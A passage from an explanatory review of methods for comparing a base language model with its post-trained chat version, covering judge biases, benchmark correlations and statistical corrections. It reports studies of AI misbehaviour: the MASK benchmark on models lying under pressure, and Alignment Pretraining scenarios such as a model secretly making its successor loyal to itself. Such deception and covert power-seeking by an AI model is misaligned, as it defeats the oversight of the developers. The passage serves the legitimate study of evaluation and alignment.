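Feuer and colleagues argue that variety matters too. A model trained on Bagel, a mixed collection of about 4 million examples, scored 10.7% on maths, while one trained on 400,000 maths examples from MetaMath scored 3.3%. The gap may also reflect Bagel's larger size and the preference optimisation in its recipe. A model trained on Numina-CoT, another specialised maths dataset, scored 13.0%, close to the 13.8% of Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, so narrow data can evidently work, at least for the subject it covers.

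The paper's tables don't include SOS-Bench scores for Llama 3 8B before fine-tuning, so the SFT and DPO results can't be compared with the base model's. The trend shows that more fine-tuning data is better than less, but it doesn't show how much any of these models improved on the base model. Fine-tuning on a small or badly chosen dataset could make a model score lower than it did before, as Gudibande and colleagues found on one factual test after training on ChatGPT conversations.

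A more controlled experiment shows what different kinds of fine-tuning data do. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. While choosing the training data, they fine-tuned the older OLMo 2 on a standard mix of 100,000 examples, then tried adding one type of data at a time:

| Added to the standard mix | AlpacaEval (judge) | MMLU | School maths (GSM8K) | Rule-checked instructions (IFEval) |
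|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 | 50.0 | 30.1 | 61.7 |
| Conversations with ChatGPT | 19.2 | 51.9 | 32.2 | 59.7 |
| Maths | 5.4 | 49.9 | 39.7 | 54.0 |
| Precise instructions | 5.5 | 51.4 | 42.2 | 74.1 |

Adding conversations more than tripled the judged score but changed the other three scores by only about two points each. Adding precise instructions raised the maths and instruction scores by 12 points each but didn't improve the judged score. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys its instructions, for example about format, so a judge's taste can't affect the result.

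AlpacaEval contains mostly ordinary requests, and a model trained on many conversations may really handle those better. Preference leakage may also have contributed, since both ChatGPT and AlpacaEval's usual judge come from OpenAI. Either way, a developer who used only AlpacaEval would have missed most of the effects of the maths and instruction data.

### A newer model gains on both kinds of test

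The loss of knowledge after DPO doesn't seem to be a general rule. Ettinger and colleagues also report results for each post-training stage of the 32B model Olmo 3.1 Instruct. Its last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, which mainly rewards answers that pass an automatic check:

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled (judge) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
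| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| Maths (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Rule-checked instructions (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the judged score by 1.1 in log-odds, the same as for the Magpie model. This time, most of the known-answer scores also rose, including those for knowledge. The 7B version shows a similar pattern. At 32B, the exception was safety, which fell by three points.

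The preference data may explain the difference. For many of its pairs, the Olmo team took the preferred answer from a 32B model and the rejected one from a 0.6B model, so the two answers probably differ in correctness as well as style. Preferred answers also tended to be longer, so the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in its chat data, which gave the model less opportunity to learn that longer is better.

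Even training on UltraFeedback doesn't always reduce knowledge. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), DPO on this dataset raised the MMLU score of a 1B OLMo 2 model from 40.6 to 41.2, while its score on the reasoning test BBH fell from 33.3 to 33.0. Feuer and colleagues warn that the choice of preference data and the size of the model could affect their result.

The opposite happened in the last stage of Olmo's training. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the competition maths score, but the judge's score fell by ten points. Someone relying on AlpacaEval would have concluded that this stage had made the model worse. It may have made the model worse at casual conversation, and the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, also fell from 28.5 to 25.0. Still, a judged score can fail to reflect a large improvement, just as it can rise after a change that has little effect on tests with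 known answers.

These results start with the SFT model, so the step from the base model is missing here too.

### Why judges still do well on leaderboards

Judges' rankings of models agree with other measures of ability, which seems odd if judges miss so much. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this agreement across 26 chat models. They combined 12 capability tests into one score, using the weighted sum that varied most across the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

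Capability scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the judged benchmark MT-Bench and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so MT-Bench behaves much like another capability test. Among base models, the correlation between MT-Bench and capability was 0.64. Some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models, so a judge can recognise ability in a base model's answers to some extent.

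More recent models show similar agreement. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared benchmark rankings of 23 post-trained models with their style-controlled ranking on Chatbot Arena:

| Benchmark | How it scores answers | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Fixed rules | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | Judge | 0.91 |
| AlignEval (Claude's verdicts) | Agreement with recorded verdicts | 0.89 |
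| MixEval | Known answers | 0.82 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Judge | 0.75 |

A rule-based test of instruction following predicted the human ranking as well as the best-known judged benchmarks did. AlignEval, which Liu, Liu and Cohan introduced, measures how often a model's choices between pairs of existing answers match a stronger model's choices, and doesn't score the model's own answers. Models that judge well also tend to write well, but a developer could raise a model's score by training it to judge, without improving its answers.

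Feuer and colleagues had found weaker agreement among eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two large collections of known-answer tests, while those two correlated with each other at 0.94. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.40 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so this comparison alone proves little.

The leaderboard results and the Llama 3 results are compatible because they compare different kinds of models. The models in *Safetywashing* range from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and the larger ones are better at almost everything. Suppose a large model's answers are 3.0 log-odds better in content than a small model's, and a biased judge gives the small model a bonus of 1.0 for presentation. The judge still ranks the two models correctly. But if two fine-tuned versions of one base model differ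 by only 0.2 in content, and the worse one gets the same bonus, the judge ranks them in the wrong order.

A comparison between a base model and its post-trained version is of the second type, since both share the same pretraining.

A leaderboard scored by a judge can rank a particular pair of models wrongly. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 2B had a length-controlled win rate of 30%, against 20% for Llama 3 8B. But the Llama model ranked higher with human voters and on IFEval and MixEval.

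### Known answers have their own problems

The form of the prompt can change a known-answer score more than a stage of training does. Chat models use a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer should begin. Feuer and colleagues found that one fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 22.8% on LiveBench with one template and 12.5% with another. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B ranged from 14.1% down to 3.8%. By comparison, the knowledge losses they measured after DPO were less than two points. A base model has no such template, so it's unclear what prompt would make the comparison with its chat version fair. A strict scoring rule can also favour the base model, as the trivia results from Thakur and colleagues show.

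Developers can train for these tests too. When Ettinger and colleagues used reinforcement learning on only IFEval-style instructions, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this trade-off. The final 32B Instruct model scored 88.8% on IFEval but 39.7% on IFBench, whose instructions were new to it. IFBench may be harder, but an evaluator shouldn't take the IFEval score as a measure of general instruction-following ability.

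A further problem is that many safety tests partly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, correlated strongly with capability (0.81). On BBQ, more capable models did better when the text contained enough information to answer (0.77), but tended to do slightly worse when it didn't and they had to avoid guessing from a stereotype (−0.37). More capable models were also more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

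One safety test in SOS-Bench measures hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model that forgets some science can score higher on safety. You can't tell from a higher average whether a model has become more careful, more capable or more ignorant.

A test of world knowledge is an especially poor substitute for a test of honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately. They give a model a task that creates pressure to say something false, such as writing a misleading press statement, then ask it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it believes. They count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. A language model extracts the claims from the text but doesn't rate their quality. The final results agreed with manual labels in 86% of a sample.

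Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such differences come more from design decisions and fine-tuning than from abilities acquired in pretraining. If so, a knowledge test does not measure the part of honesty that post-training is most likely to change.

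Post-training can also make a model worse at expressing the right amount of uncertainty, which is part of honesty, and neither a judge nor an accuracy score would reveal this. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns its answers a probability of 70%. In *Safetywashing*, the average calibration error on multiple-choice questions was 11.5% higher for chat models than for base models. Measuring this error requires the probabilities behind many answers, which a judge reading one answer does not see.

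## Which corrections make the comparison fairer?

Tests with known answers can't assess a condolence letter or advice about a difficult boss, so evaluators will keep using judges and raters. Evaluators can make the comparison fairer by changing the answers before judging, changing the judge, or correcting the scores afterwards.

### Give both answers the same format

A judge's preference for headings makes no difference if both answers are in plain prose. Soumik recommends that evaluators either put both answers in plain prose or tell the judge to disregard formatting. Matching the format seems safer, since judges sometimes ignore their instructions.

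Format matters most for technical questions. Soumik's bias score measures which format a judge prefers when the content is the same, from −1 (always plain prose) to +1 (always markdown). On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored +1.00. On creative writing, Gemini scored +0.25 and Claude scored 0, while GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each score comes from only ten questions, with the two versions shown in both orders.

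Two people also read 30 of the pairs and chose the response with markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for four of the five judges on the same pairs. Removing the markdown would therefore take away little that these two readers cared about.

A simple program can delete the markdown symbols without any risk of correcting facts, but it leaves phrases like "Happy to help!" in place, and a list without its bullets may read badly. A language model can also change the tone and the order of points, but it may add or repair content. If the base model wrote that boiling an egg until the yolk is firm takes sixteen minutes, and the rewriter changes this to ten, the base model gets credit for the rewriter's correction.

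An evaluator can test a rewriter before trusting it:

- Plant false facts in a sample of answers from both models and count how many survive the rewriting.
- Rewrite answers to questions with an answer key, and confirm that neither model's accuracy changes.
- List the claims in some open-ended answers before and after, and look for any that appeared or vanished.

Withholding the question from the rewriter should also make it less likely to supply its own answer.

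The evaluator should run both answers through the rewriter, even if one is already plain. Otherwise only one will contain the rewriter's phrasing, which may affect the judge's choice. Before rewriting, the evaluator should cut the base model's output with a fixed stopping rule. Otherwise, if the output continues past the answer into a forum thread, the rewriter will determine where the answer ends.

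### A judge can agree with people more and still be unfair

Soumik implemented nine judging strategies with five judges, and the main comparison covers five of the strategies. The rubric asks the judge to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. "Reasoning" makes the judge analyse the answers step by step before its verdict. "Both orders" turns a reversed verdict into a tie, and "combined" uses all three. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, in percent:

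| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

The combined strategy clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash, but most of the other differences could be due to chance. Using both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's accuracy there fell from 73% to 62% because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties.

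However, a judge that agrees more often with people about two assistants isn't necessarily fairer to a base model. Claude's other scores show why:

| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain prompt | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Preference for markdown | +0.68 | +0.49 | +0.73 |
| Preference for answers with added filler | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

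The combined strategy produced the best agreement and also the strongest preference for markdown. It turned one judge's mild dislike of filler into a mild preference for it, and made three of the other four judges more favourable to it too. The rubric may be partly responsible, since a longer answer can easily look more complete and more deeply reasoned. Reasoning alone reduced Claude's and Gemini Pro's preference for markdown, but most of it remained.

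Narrow criteria are probably fairer than broad ones for a comparison with a base model. Length and layout influence a judge less when the question is "Are both boiling times right?" than when it is "How complete is this answer?" Any reference answer should be a bare list of facts, so that it doesn't favour the assistant's style.

### What a panel can average out

A panel of judges from several developers can reduce biases that differ between judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, tried to go further and use the panel's consensus to correct each judge. They used Elo ratings, which change after each comparison by

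K × (result − expected result)

where K sets how much a single comparison counts. In the ordinary version K is fixed. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and replaces the win or loss with a value in between. Its inputs describe how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can discount a verdict in favour of text that resembles the judge's. Training pulls every judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges and needs no human labels.

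On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the standard deviation of a model's rating across judges from 194 to 71 points. The judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who can run all ten would do better to average their ratings without UDA.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually well-calibrated judge can become less accurate when UDA pulls it towards the others. In the following invented example, three judges give assistant-style text a bonus or penalty in log-odds, and the correction moves each judge halfway to the average:

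| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite biases, before | +0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Opposite biases, after | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.05 | 0.8 |
| Similar biases, before | +1.0 | +0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Similar biases, after | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.3 | 1.8 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a simplified correction like this can't increase the total error. But when the biases all point the same way, it doesn't reduce the total either, and only shifts some of the error to judge C, which had been unbiased. Comparing a base model with an assistant is probably closer to this case, because nearly all judges are assistants themselves.

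Greater agreement between judges doesn't show that a correction worked. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

### Correct the scores with a few human labels

Human labels can reveal a bias that all the judges share. Suppose a judge marks each answer as right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both from a small sample that humans have also marked, then apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

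true accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented example, a base model and its post-trained version are both right 60% of the time. The judge is stricter with the base model because its answers are blunt, accepting 80% of the right ones and rejecting 90% of the wrong ones. It is more lenient with the post-trained version, accepting 95% of its right answers and rejecting only 60% of its wrong ones.

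The base model's score is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 52%. The assistant's is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 73%. With each model's own error rates, the formula gives (0.52 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70 = 60% for the base model and (0.73 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 60% for the assistant. It goes badly wrong if the evaluator uses one set of error rates for both:

| | Base | Post-trained | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 |
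| Judge's uncorrected score | 52% | 73% | 21 |
| Corrected with the assistant's error rates | 22% | 60% | 38 |
| Corrected with error rates from a pooled sample | 43% | 77% | 34 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Using the same error rates for both models makes the gap larger because the formula divides the uncorrected gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge, less than 1 for an imperfect one, and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The formula with shared rates can undo the effect of random mistakes, but it can't show whether the judge treats the two models differently.

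This also happens with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions with a known answer key. These are the estimates of Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points:

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's uncorrected score | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
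| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Dividing the uncorrected gap by 0.38 gives the −33 in the table. Using separate error rates for each model avoided that overconfident error but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

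Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. A small difference doesn't guarantee that it is safe to use the same error rates for both models. On maths questions, the judge's J didn't differ detectably between the models, but using shared error rates still changed the gap between them from +0.3 points, nearly a tie, to −8.9 points. Fiedler uses "base model" to mean whichever model is under evaluation, so applying these results to pretrained-only models is an inference. Separate error rates seem even more necessary when comparing base and assistant models, because their answers look so different.

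The last method in the table, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose humans mark 58% of 200 sampled assistant answers as right. The judge accepts 71.5% of those 200 and 73% of all the answers, so by the judge's standards the sample was slightly worse than the whole set. Adding this 1.5-point difference, weighted by λ = 0.67, raises the estimate to 58 + 0.67 × 1.5 ≈ 59%. PPI++, a version of this method, sets λ according to how informative the judge's verdicts are about the human ones. If they are uninformative, λ is about zero and the estimate stays close to the human average.

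In the invented example, if humans labeled 200 random answers from each model and the judge marked an unlimited number, the margin of error on the gap would be about 11 points with the formula, 10 with the human labels alone and 7 with PPI++. The formula does worse than ignoring the judge because dividing by J also magnifies the noise. According to Fiedler, simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also showed that PPI++ had its largest advantage over the formula when the judge was poor.

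Lee and colleagues also worked out when the formula beats human labels alone. Their result implies that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

In an Arena test that included the base model LLaMA-13B, estimating the judge's error rates separately for each of six models brought all six win rates closer to the human ones. But the average 95% interval was 27 points wide for LLaMA and 18 for its fine-tuned version, Vicuna, so the correction could reveal only large differences.

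Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the labelled sample has a different share of right answers from the full set, but prediction-powered inference can become biased. Drawing the sample at random from the outputs being evaluated avoids this problem. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most of these methods assume nobody used earlier verdicts to choose what to label next. An evaluator who sends humans only the surprising cases therefore needs a method designed for such selective labelling.

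These corrections don't help if the human labels have the same bias as the judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when labels are faulty, the estimated error rates measure the judge's agreement with the annotator rather than with the truth. An evaluator who knows the human error rate can correct for it, but only by assuming that human and judge errors are independent given the true answer. That assumption seems unlikely to hold here, because an authoritative tone can mislead both.

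### Ask people separate questions

Experts with sources and enough time should label correctness, using the plain-format versions without model names. A separate group of likely users can say which of the original answers they would rather receive. Using two groups keeps an attractive layout from influencing the accuracy marks, and evaluators can then report when users prefer the assistant even though it is no more accurate.

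Each rater should see the answers in a random order. In Soumik's small study of markdown, a third volunteer picked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, markdown came first in about half of them, so these votes split 14 to 16 between the formats and didn't look like a preference for either. Soumik left this volunteer out.

The other two readers, including Soumik, agreed on only 53% of the pairs, where chance alone would give 50%. Their 57% preference for markdown has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could easily reflect no preference. If the agreement rate weren't reported, someone might mistake the 57% for a mild preference that both readers shared. Low agreement on preferences may just mean that tastes differ, but when raters disagree about a fact, such as whether a boiling time is correct, at least one of them is wrong, and they may need better sources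 or more time.

After raters vote, an evaluator can also ask them which answer they think came from the assistant. If they still guess correctly most of the time in the plain-format condition, the rewriting hasn't hidden the assistant's style.

### Leave the judge out

For some questions about values, an evaluator can have the model choose between fixed options instead of writing an answer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers prompted the model to answer with a single letter, so length, tone and rambling couldn't affect the score.

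The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different pretraining data, then gave them all the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They averaged each result over eight prompt formats, made from four wordings and both orders of the options. This table shows how often models chose the misaligned action, in percent, on scenarios based on articles and similar sources:

| Pretraining data | Base | Post-trained, instructions only | Post-trained, told "You are an AI assistant" |
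|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Extra texts about misaligned AI | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Extra texts about aligned AI | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Texts about aligned AI added only at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 |

Post-training reduced misaligned choices in the first and third models but slightly increased them in the fourth, which was the best aligned of the four main variants. The rate rose much more in the last model, from 0.9% to 15.2%. Tice and colleagues suggest that the post-training data focused on misuse, such as toxic requests, while the scenarios are about deception and power-seeking.

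The base and post-trained models got different sets of prompts, which weakens the comparison. The base models' prompts began with a statement that the model was an AI, so the last column is the closer match. In that column, post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate by 3.7 points instead of 9.8, with standard errors of about two points on each rate.

A model may also favour one letter regardless of what the options say. A model that always picks A would score 50% after averaging over both orders, whatever its values. The base model with ordinary data favoured one position most strongly, so part of its 44.7% may reflect this bias.

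All the models had also been trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions before post-training, and supervised fine-tuning repeated them. A base model without this training might choose closer to random, then seem to gain better values when post-training teaches it the format. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that a single choice between two options is much simpler than a realistic situation.

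An evaluator can avoid multiple-choice letters by measuring the probability a model assigns to two complete answers. Nadaf subtracts the log-probability of an aligned answer from that of a misaligned answer of the same length. A judge has to sort the answers into aligned and misaligned beforehand, but doesn't score anything the tested model writes. Nadaf used this method on an instruction-tuned model. For a comparison with a base model, both answers should also have the same style, or the measure will partly reflect how probable each style is under each model.

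### A design for one base model and its chat version

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what post-training added to one model. Before looking at any scores, they set the prompts, the in-context examples, the stopping rule, the token limit and the judge's instructions. They collect answers from the base model with and without the examples, and from the chat model with its usual template. They then use a tested rewriter to make plain-format copies of the answers.

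A judge from an unrelated family compares the answers in both orders, reasoning before each verdict. The win rates here are invented:

| Chat model's opponent | Format | Chat model's win rate | Log-odds | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | Original | 95% | 2.9 | Everything that changes for a user who types a bare question |
| Base model with examples | Original | 80% | 1.4 | What post-training adds beyond the examples, including presentation |
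| Base model with examples | Plain | 69% | 0.8 | Content, plus any style the rewriter left in |

The examples reduce the original log-odds advantage by 1.5, and matching the format reduces it by another 0.6. If the two models' answer lengths overlap enough, a length-controlled win rate can show how much of the remaining 0.8 depends on length.

The 0.8 could still include a preference for confident mistakes. To check this, experts use sources to label the accuracy of 200 randomly chosen plain-format answers from the chat model and 200 from the base model prompted with examples. The evaluator uses these labels to correct the judge's accuracy scores separately for each model. If the corrected scores are about equal, the chat model's remaining advantage comes from something other than accuracy, such as more useful detail or a tone the judge favors.

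People likely to use the models compare the original answers, which shows whether they want the presentation that the plain format removed. When the comparison is about values, both models choose between the same pairs of actions, with the same wording and in both orders. The base model may need a few examples to answer with a letter. The correct letters in those examples should be split evenly between A and B, and the questions should be unrelated to values.

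Finally, the evaluator gives the chat model the same in-context examples as the base model and repeats the plain-format comparison. Now only the training differs. The examples may still suit one model better, so the evaluator should report the chat model's results both with and without them.
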